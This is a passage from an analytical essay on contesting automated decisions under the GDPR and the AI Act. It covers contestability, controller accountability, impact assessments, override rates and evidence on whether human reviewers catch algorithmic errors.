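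This is only possible if the system has kept the necessary information. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, therefore proposes "contestability by design", in which developers treat the ability to contest a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Almada worries that data subjects may lack the information to use their right, and that the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. For the bank, contestability by design could mean storing the data and software version behind each refusal, and making it possible to correct one entry and run the assessment again. Almada ties contestability more closely to human intervention than Sarra does. In a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, Almada writes that a contestable system must at least allow users and third parties to effectively seek human intervention.

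In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that American law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions. Recent proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems before their use, which this right would supplement. They sort possible designs along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from procedural guarantees to substantive rights. A 14-day deadline for a bank's reply would be a procedural rule, and a duty to hear the customer fairly would be a procedural standard. A substantive right could entitle the customer to have any refusal based on another person's data reversed.

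Article 22(3) is closest to a procedural standard, because it gives people a right to contest a decision without specifying when they should win. This leaves room to treat a decision about a credit card differently from one about a job application. It also lets each controller decide how seriously to take the right, at least until an authority or court objects. A precise rule is easier for customers to rely on and for regulators to check, though a bank could meet a 14-day deadline by sending a form letter. In practice, the choice between a standard and a precise rule matters more than whether contesting formally includes human intervention. Marta would gain little from Sarra's broad concept of contesting if no one had specified what the bank must do when she writes.

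### What people ask for when they imagine contesting

These accounts rest mainly on legal texts and theory. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 21 people who could plausibly face such a decision, all with experience of renting out their homes for short stays. They chose seven participants with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high. Nine had their rental property in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and five in four other countries.

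The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate which reports of illegal holiday rentals were worth investigating. The city had not deployed it by January 2024. Each participant read a fictional letter, adapted to their own city, in which the housing department warned them about an illegal rental. The letter mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. Participants then received an information sheet about the system that listed the factors that had raised their risk score. The largest were the street code (+3.87) and whether the person who reported them was anonymous (+2.5).

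All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the list of factors. One asked whether the city was accusing them of an offence or only of a probability, and demanded, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." The participants wanted a justification, meaning the rule they had broken and the evidence for it. This supports Sarra's distinction between how a system reached a result and why anyone should accept it.

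Participants with little knowledge of AI mostly did not want to know how the system worked, because they did not see how they could use the information. Those with some technical background wanted to know about the data. Only people with experience of fairness in AI were ready to challenge the weights, the model or the way the city had developed it. The Court of Justice's preference for a short explanation therefore suits most people. But if nobody receives the technical details, errors in the model will go unchallenged.

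The hardest case was a person who had never rented out the property, because it is difficult to prove that no tourists ever stayed, whereas someone with a licence can produce it. Some participants began to question the system as well as its result only in this case. Many resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for their time if the system was wrong. One thought that the city's employees should contest the algorithm's output themselves before sending a letter, which is in effect a request for prior review.

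Many participants also wanted help from an independent third party who knew both the law and the technology, could ask questions on their behalf and had information about similar cases. Participants thought challenging the system as a group was more realistic than doing so alone. One would not have tried to discredit the system if nobody else had received a letter, but would have considered joining others who had.

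The interview participants were imagining a dispute, so what they expected to need may differ from what works. They were also not a cross-section of the public. The team recruited them through online housing channels, posters at the university and personal contacts, and 13 of the 21 had a background in computer science, engineering or law. People who depend on a benefit and have just lost it may need more support than this group did, and sooner. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a separate online study in which explanations and appeal mechanisms made a decision process seem fairer to people. However, an appeal procedure can have this effect without correcting any decisions.

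### Who contests, and which errors come to light

Even a procedure with all six steps helps only the people who use it. Reuben Binns points out that some people are better equipped to contest than others, and that nobody contests a mistake in their own favour. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) nonetheless argues that only human judgment can treat a case on its own merits, without generalising from previous cases. But if only some people get this treatment, human judgment can itself become a source of inequality.

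To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose the bank's system wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and wrongly approves another 1,000. People in group A contest 20% of their wrongful refusals, people in group B contest 5%, and 80% of these challenges succeed.

| | Errors | Contested | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongful refusals, group A | 500 | 100 | 80 | 420 |
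| Wrongful refusals, group B | 500 | 25 | 20 | 480 |
| Wrongful approvals | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The system made the same number of wrongful refusals in both groups, but after the contests, group B has 60 more uncorrected refusals than group A. The procedure has introduced an inequality that the algorithm did not have, and it has left 900 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals in place. Better reviewers would make little difference, since even if every contest succeeded, corrections would rise only from 100 to 125. If group B contested as often as group A, corrections would rise to 160 and the gap would close.

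The contest rates are assumptions, and the real gap will vary by setting. But in the survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues describe, 245 chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. The reported results do not show whether these people were worse off than those who appealed. In the Delft interviews, the imbalance of power between citizen and reviewer seemed greater when the citizen knew little about AI or was unfamiliar with the country's administration.

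Mistaken approvals that go uncorrected can harm the people who receive them, as well as others. A borrower may be unable to repay a loan that the bank should not have granted. When a university has a fixed number of places, each wrongful admission takes a place from another applicant. That applicant can contest their own refusal, but is unlikely to know about the mistake that caused it.

One reply to Binns is that 100 corrected refusals are better than none. Abolishing the right would make the groups equal by leaving all 1,000 refusals in place, which helps nobody in group B. This reply is convincing for credit cards, since the bank can issue as many as it likes. It is weaker for university places, because a successful appeal by someone in group A may use up a place that would have gone to someone in group B. In either case, Binns's objection is a reason not to rely on individual contests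 alone, and Kaminski and Urban don't propose relying on them alone.

Assisted appeals address the unequal contest rates directly. The bank could explain in the refusal letter how to object, and an advice service or a mediator of the kind the Delft participants wanted could help people write the objection. In the example, group B would need to contest 75 more decisions to match group A, and 60 of those contests would succeed. Somebody has to pay for this help, and if people have to find it themselves, group A may again be quicker to use it.

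Collective complaints can help people who never complain. Suppose 200 of the wrongful refusals, spread evenly over both groups, happened because the system confused applicants who share a name, as it did with Marta. If one complaint leads the bank to search for all such cases, the bank can correct 200 refusals, twice as many as all the individual contests together. The GDPR helps a little. Under Article 80, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them, and member states may allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. The Houston teachers also went to court as a group, with their union.

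But somebody has to recognise the pattern first, and each applicant sees only one refusal. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviews of individual decisions may not reveal systemic problems such as discrimination, and suggest third-party audits to find them. Of these remedies, only audits would also cover the 1,000 wrongful approvals, because an auditor can check a sample of approved applications without waiting for a complaint.

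## What does a controller need in order to answer for a decision?

An auditor can learn something from a sample of approved applications only if the bank has recorded how it decided them. The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR gives the bank a reason to keep such records, because it must be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 24 also requires a controller to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risks, and to review and update them where necessary.

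Under Recital 74 of the preamble, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* page, the controller should also be able to demonstrate that these measures are effective. So a bank that relies on human review has to show that the reviews work, not just that it employs reviewers.

### Answering to someone

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies, but the definition also fits a private bank. When a data protection authority investigates the bank's refusals, the bank is the actor and the authority is the forum. The consequence might be a fine or an order to stop.

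The authority need not punish the bank. According to Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but can be very effective in getting people redress.

By this definition, some of what organisations do in the name of accountability is transparency or participation instead. A bank that publishes a description of its algorithm is being transparent. This may help a forum, but nobody has to read the description or question the bank about it. A benefits office that asks claimants for their views on a planned system, as Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires "where appropriate", is letting them participate, but it does not have to justify itself to them afterwards.

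An algorithmic decision is usually the work of several people, including the developers, the manager who chose the cut-off score and the caseworker who signed the letter. It can be difficult to find out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". One solution is to hold the whole organisation to account, and the GDPR does this by placing its duties on the controller. An authority can act against a bank without working out which employee made the mistake, though people within the bank may still blame the reviewer.

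### Control, responsibility and proof

According to Lazcoz and de Hert, an accountable controller takes control of its processing and can prove that it has done so. An organisation can have control, legal responsibility or the ability to prove compliance without having the other two. A controller has control if its staff understand what the system does, notice when it goes wrong and can change the result. The law makes the controller responsible whether or not it has any control. To prove compliance, the controller needs evidence that an outsider can check.

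Suppose the caseworkers at Marta's benefits office examine every file and often correct the algorithm, but the office stores only the final decisions. The office has control, but it could not tell the authority how often the caseworkers disagree with the algorithm. It may therefore fail to meet Article 5(2) even if its decisions are excellent.

If a bank refuses customers because of a score that it bought from an agency and does not understand, the bank is legally responsible for the refusals but has no real control over them.

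An office can also have plenty of paperwork and little control. It may keep training certificates and a signed form for every file while its caseworkers sign without reading, so the forms prove only that somebody signed. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar habit among teams that have to document human oversight. They point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, although a chart of who could intervene doesn't show whether anyone did.

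### How an impact assessment can test human review

The controller's impact assessment under Article 35 must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. Lazcoz and de Hert treat human intervention as one of these measures, so the controller has to examine it like any other. The controller first has to identify whether it is providing prior review or relying on an exception, because this determines when the human must be able to intervene.

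Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published criteria for judging the human's part in March 2024. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* groups them under four headings:

- **Competence.** The reviewer needs the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision cannot change it, or the algorithm's prediction of reoffending that informed it.
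- **Training.** The reviewer must be able to evaluate both the decision and the system's limitations. To dispute an automated diagnosis, for example, a health professional needs to know the relevant specialty.
- **Independence and diligence.** An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many decisions they can dispute. Reviewers may also defer to the machine of their own accord, so the AEPD wants continuous checks on the process, in some cases with more than one reviewer.
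- **Means.** The reviewer needs suitable tools, the relevant information, enough time, and a chance to intervene before the decision affects anyone. This last condition is hard to meet if a system decides whether a passenger may board a flight that is about to leave.

The AEPD illustrates the need for time with an employee who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute in an eight-hour day without breaks. Anyone can see from the workload alone, without studying the employee's decisions, that this arrangement cannot work.

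But good conditions do not guarantee good reviews. A well-trained caseworker with plenty of time may still accept every wrong proposal. The assessment therefore also has to cover the effect of the reviews on outcomes. For Marta's benefits office, with invented details, it might record the following:

| Question | An answer that shows little | An answer an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A caseworker | Caseworkers who have passed a test on benefits law and the system's known errors |
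| At what stage? | Before the final decision | After the algorithm's proposal and before any letter goes out |
| With what authority? | Caseworkers may reject a proposal | They may reject it without a supervisor's approval, and the records show that they do |
| With how much time? | Sufficient time | 40 files in a working day of 7.5 hours, or about 11 minutes each |
| With what information? | The case file | The original documents, the grounds for the proposal and anything the claimant has sent |
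| With what effect? | Caseworkers changed 2% of proposals | The number of wrong proposals they corrected, and of correct proposals they made wrong |

The office can answer most of these questions before it launches the system, when it has to carry out the assessment. It has no real outcomes to measure at that point, but it could try out the review on old cases. Lazcoz and de Hert note that a reviewer's formal authority and competence change little over time, while the other requirements need to be assessed continuously. Under Article 35, however, the controller only has to check its processing against the assessment "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes.

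In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the lawyer Anna Levitina wants controllers to assess the reviewers themselves, because people bring their own errors and biases. Controllers would set standards for reviewers' skills, review their performance regularly and require them to explain their overrides. They would also protect employees who report problems. Levitina's standards include moral qualities such as integrity and benevolence, which are much harder to test than whether a caseworker notices a wrong date of birth. An employer could also misuse individual assessments by blaming employees for poor results caused by an impossible workload, such as having to read 21 pages a minute.

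### One decision or many?

As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, a controller cannot tell from one confirmed proposal whether the caseworker thought about the case, so it has to look at many. One override is not enough evidence either, since the same caseworker may have accepted the previous hundred proposals without looking.

They contrast their position with that of Noto La Diega, in *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (2018). Noto La Diega found it unclear whether Article 22 applies when an algorithm takes a decision and a human then reviews it. The review might count as meaningful human input, but this would have to be assessed "on a case-by-case basis". Noto La Diega also worried that data subjects often cannot tell what part the human played, and so would have preferred Article 22 to apply whenever a human is not clearly taking the final decision.

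The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. A controller wants to know whether its arrangement works in general. A court that hears Marta's complaint has to decide whether a human had a meaningful part in the decision about her. Even if the office's caseworkers correct most errors, the one assigned to her file may not have opened it.

Individual records can sometimes prove that a review was nominal. If the log shows that the caseworker confirmed the refusal after four seconds without opening any documents, the court does not need statistics. But if the caseworker spent ten minutes on the file and then agreed with a wrong proposal, the log cannot show whether automation bias was the reason. Lazcoz and de Hert are right that somebody has to look at many decisions to find that out. A controller needs both kinds of evidence because it may have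 to answer for a single decision or for the whole system.

### What an override rate hides

The easiest figure to collect from many decisions is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose an algorithm proposes to grant or refuse a benefit in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Caseworkers override 20 proposals. In 15 of these cases the algorithm was wrong, so they correct an error. In the other five it was right, so they create one. The number of wrong decisions after the review is:

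100 − 15 + 5 = 90

The override rate is 2%, but this figure does not reveal that the caseworkers missed 85 of the 100 errors. Other groups of caseworkers could have the same rate with quite different results:

| Wrong proposals | Overrides | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 0 | 80 |
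| 100 | 20 | 2% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If a system is wrong in only 20 cases, a 2% override rate can mean that reviewers corrected every error and changed nothing else. In the last row, caseworkers intervene five times as often as in the first, with no benefit. A regulator that required a minimum override rate could therefore make decisions worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs.

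The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement is. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often the system was wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

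It is also unclear whether the caseworkers in the example pass the legal test. They have some actual influence on the result, which the Article 29 Working Party required, and they make the decisions slightly more accurate. But they also signed off on 85 of the algorithm's errors, and the GDPR does not specify how many errors reviewers have to catch. An authority can at least judge the matter if the assessment reports these numbers, which it could not do from the override rate alone.

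### Audits and test cases

The office in the example does not know which 100 proposals are wrong. To find out, it can have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the algorithm's proposal or the first caseworker's decision. The sample has to include cases where the first caseworker agreed with the algorithm, because an audit of the 20 overrides alone would show that 75% were correct but miss the 85 errors among the 980 confirmed proposals.

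Audits of this kind need many cases. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 wrong proposals, and the caseworkers would have corrected about three of them. With so few errors in the sample, the true share that caseworkers catch could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

Test cases with known answers are more efficient. The office could slip 100 fictional files with wrong proposals into the caseworkers' normal work over several months. If the caseworkers caught 15, the plausible range would narrow to about 9–24%. The office would also need fictional files with correct proposals to see how often caseworkers reject those.

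Airport security already works this way. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately notifies screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people attentive when real errors are rare, but it also produces data on their performance.

Caseworkers may learn to recognise test files, and the office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Both methods also assume that each case has a correct answer. This is reasonable for a wrong date of birth, but two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether someone's hardship is exceptional. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers criteria for a good decision in such cases, and auditors would need the same criteria.

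The rest of the EDPS guidance is about making reviews effective. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. To help meet these conditions, the EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training. Where time allows, reviewers could also record their own decision before seeing the system's.

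The guidance says that external auditors should regularly check human oversight, including how much reviewers rely on the system and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge it. Culture mattered in the Polish employment service, where advisers had formal authority to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

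The EDPS also discusses having humans review only a sample of automated decisions when there are too many to check them all. It warns that harm may already have occurred by the time of the review, and that the review doesn't protect people outside the sample. Under Article 22, a decision that nobody looks at before it takes effect is still solely automated, however carefully the controller examines others. A benefits office that has to provide prior review can use a sample to test its caseworkers, but they still have to review each decision before it takes effect.

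### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act adds duties for the deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to qualified people and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

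Article 26 of the Act also requires deployers to use the information they receive from the provider when they carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. For Marta's benefits office, this information could include the system's known limitations and the provider's oversight measures, which would help the office choose test files.

Deployers must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* dispute, which lasted for years. The logs may also lack the most useful evidence, since Article 26 does not require a record of what the reviewer looked at or why they agreed with the system. A controller that wants to prove its reviews are meaningful may therefore have to keep more than the Act requires. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with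 the governance rules in financial services law.

Levitina criticises Article 26 because it does not explicitly require deployers to check that their overseers have the required competence. Without such a check, the competence requirement may have no effect in practice. Levitina sees a remedy in Article 27, under which some deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must cover human oversight, and Levitina would use it to examine the overseers' abilities and performance too.

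Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some other deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives banks and insurers as examples. The benefits office and the bank would both have to do this assessment, while an ordinary company that uses AI to select job applicants generally would not. Under the rule on overlap, as reproduced by the consultancy activeMind.legal, the new assessment complements a GDPR impact assessment that already meets one of the obligations in Article 27. A controller therefore does not have to start again, but it could copy an untested claim about human review from the earlier assessment into the new one.

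Neither article applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page gives the same starting dates as for Article 14.

### When review proves meaningless

Suppose the benefits office tests its caseworkers and finds that they catch almost none of the algorithm's errors. Their review is meaningless by Lazcoz and de Hert's standard. The office cannot then keep the caseworkers in place and still call the decisions human.

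The office should first try a different arrangement. It could give caseworkers fewer files, or show them the algorithm's proposal only after they have recorded their own decision. It could also divide the work as Binns suggests, so that the algorithm searches for patterns across many cases and the human considers the individual's circumstances. The office then has to repeat the test. If caseworkers now correct 60 of the 100 errors and still create five new ones, the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 45.

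Some systems are so flawed that human review can't make up for their defects. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system, and thinks organisations should reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. If the algorithm in the example is wrong in 100 cases because it confuses people who share a name, the office would do better to correct the matching than to train caseworkers to spot the mistakes.

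If nothing makes the review meaningful, the decisions are solely automated. The office then has to stop making them this way unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. For benefits, that exception would in practice be a law that authorises automation.

Under Article 36, a controller must consult the data protection authority before processing begins if the impact assessment shows a high risk that the controller has not reduced. The authority can then give written advice or use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing.

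### Who checks the controller?

One objection is that the controller is testing itself. It chooses the reviewers, the sample and the measure of success, and has little reason to look for results that would force it to abandon an expensive system. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which controllers put formal compliance ahead of protecting people. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that impact assessments are mainly self-assessments, though the authorities may review them.

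Prior consultation does not solve the problem, because the controller itself decides whether the remaining risk requires it. An office that overestimates its caseworkers will conclude that they reduce the risk enough and see no need to consult anyone.

A data protection officer offers some independence. A controller that has appointed one must seek the officer's advice on the impact assessment, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. Levitina wants these officers to check the quality of human review as well. But the controller pays the officer's salary, not every controller must appoint one, and an officer who does not understand the system will be of little help.

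In Bovens's terms, an impact assessment becomes part of an accountability relationship only when a forum, such as an authority or a court, can demand it, question the controller about it and act on the answers. English courts did this in a case, cited by Lazcoz and de Hert, about South Wales Police's use of face recognition. In 2019 the High Court held that a reasonable attempt at an impact assessment is not enough and that the court itself has to decide whether the controller has complied, though it would not necessarily replace the controller's view with its own on every matter. The High Court accepted the force's assessment, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found it deficient.

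Article 5(2) also makes ignorance risky for the controller, because an office must demonstrate that its caseworkers' reviews are meaningful and cannot do so if it has never tested the caseworkers. But the rule has little effect if nobody asks for that evidence, and Levitina points out that enforcement may be slow or limited.

Self-assessment is thus useful for producing evidence, but a poor way of judging it. The office can run the tests and keep the files, while an external auditor draws the sample and decides the cases again. The EDPS reports a proposal by Laux that institutions publish the results of empirical tests of their human oversight, and it calls for standard measures that would let regulators compare them. An authority could also supply the test files, since an office that writes its own can make them easy.

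## Do human reviewers keep control of automated decisions?

Contestability and accountability both depend on reviewers who can recognize wrong outputs and will change them. If the bank's reviewer can't do this, Marta's complaint gets her nothing, and if the caseworkers at her benefits office can't, the office has little control over its decisions, however well it documents them. An authority that supplied test files to the office would want to know what result to expect.

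*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that reviewers can rely too much on an algorithm's outputs (automation bias) or reject outputs they should follow (algorithm aversion). Complex tasks and time pressure may make over-reliance worse. An office can have both problems at once, so it can't solve them just by telling caseworkers to trust the system more, or less.

### Do people improve on the system's results?

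The broadest evidence comes from experiments that compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 such experiments, expressing each difference in standard deviations so that results measured on different scales could be combined.

Most of those experiments involved traditional AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same:

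| Experiments | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mostly traditional AI (2024) | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Generative AI (2026) | +0.53 | −0.35 |

To find out whether human review adds anything, a bank has to compare the reviewed decisions with those the system would have made by itself. Comparing its staff's work with and without the system will show the kind of improvement in the first column of figures, but the system alone may account for all of it. In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI brought gains when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

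This is awkward for the law because organisations often adopt a system believing it predicts better than their staff. But a system that is more accurate overall can still be wrong in cases where a person has better information. Marta's caseworker might judge 1,000 applications less accurately than the algorithm, but could see that the employer's record had a different date of birth. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which fits the division of labour that Binns proposes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

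They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. If a system is usually right, a persuasive explanation could raise average performance by making people follow the system more often, including when it is wrong.

These averages can't predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. The experiments measured outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and over 90% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, a controller can no longer assume that adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate.

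### Reviewers who knew that the system was biased

In a 2023 study of how people treat algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc distinguished automation bias from "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. A reviewer who adheres selectively may look independent because they reject some of the advice, but their prejudices determine which errors they let through.

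The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. Each had five minutes to solve as many sums as possible. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back.

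The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the model gave each characteristic.

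The warning did not protect the applicants. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Those who decided without a model favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women.

Yet these professionals often went against the model. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. The system's bias still affected their choices, even though this much disagreement would reassure an authority worried about nominal review. Measured by what they earned, the professionals picked applicants no better with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice.

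The participants had a financial reason to tolerate the bias, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%). A bank's staff may face the same conflict between fairness and profit. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether their past decisions had been right.

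Comparing the three groups shows how advice changed people's choices, which records from a real bank would rarely show. But solving sums is a crude substitute for doing a job, and the professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant. They could not phone anyone or ask for a document, which is how a caseworker might discover that a file describes the wrong person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether reviewers filter out a system's biases than of whether they notice factual mistakes.

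The Centre concluded that individual oversight is not enough. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override an automated decision, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and feedback to decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

### What happens in real offices

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the county's screening tool estimates how likely it is that the child will be removed from home within two years. Staff use this score to help decide whether to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when some of the scores were wrong and found that staff were able to override many of the errors.

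This is important evidence that review can work, because it comes from trained staff making real decisions about children. They had the report itself as well as the score, and the county told them that the tool did not dictate the outcome. But the study covers one tool in one agency, and it can't show which of these conditions made review effective or whether the same staff would notice subtler errors.

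Staff at Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely changed the automated profiles that sorted unemployed people into categories. Automation bias could explain this, but so could the pressure from managers that the EDPS describes, so the low override rate may be poor evidence of the advisers' judgement. The records would look the same whether an adviser missed a mistake, noticed it but left it alone, or had only correct profiles to review.

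Most field evidence shows how people behave under real workloads and real managers, but seldom shows which outputs were wrong. The Allegheny study is valuable because the researchers could identify erroneous scores. When police in London used live face recognition, officers' judgments could also be checked against the truth, and they judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

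### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The London example comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), which surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that staff are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on what people can do, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect.

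The restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most controversial systems, because a human already makes the final decision in most courts and child welfare agencies. As worded, they also let an organisation avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party tried to prevent this under the GDPR by requiring the reviewer to have actual influence on the result.

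Giving staff discretion doesn't solve the problem if they use it badly. Green cites experiments in which people rejected accurate predictions and accepted inaccurate ones, as well as evidence that judges depart from risk scores often but unequally. Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually rely on reviewers to understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But in studies, automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output, and explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations.

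Green's other objection is that human oversight creates "a false sense of security". Because a person makes the final decision, an agency may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to consult a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the judge's discretion is no substitute for checking whether the tool is good enough.

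Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a study that similarly found that human involvement increased the uptake of automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. If this is common, people accept automated systems partly because of a safeguard that makes their decisions less accurate.

Human oversight can also make it easier for an organisation to avoid answering for its choice to use an algorithm, because it can blame the reviewer instead. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the technology had not failed. The companies that made the system also blamed its users. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of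 the time, and the department used it anyway.

Green's evidence is several years old. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the two meta-analyses support the general conclusion that a reviewer is not a reliable safeguard, but not the stronger claim that review almost never helps. The Allegheny study, which Green mentions as an exception, doesn't support that stronger claim either.

### Should institutions have to prove that review works first?

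Green would require government agencies to justify a system before they use it, and to get approval for it from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green doesn't propose to remove the reviewers and let the algorithms decide.

The agency would first ask whether to use an algorithm at all. Green would prohibit some uses, including face recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can decide with little or no human involvement, and too much involvement may make decisions worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

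If the agency wants people and an algorithm to work together, it has to test the combination. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public to find where the collaboration fails, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency could adopt the system only if the tests suggested that decisions would improve and that officials could perform the oversight expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

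Green's example of approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. The caseworkers at Marta's benefits office would have to pass their tests before the algorithm marked any application for refusal, and elected representatives would see the results.

In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends that organisations use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Walter cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

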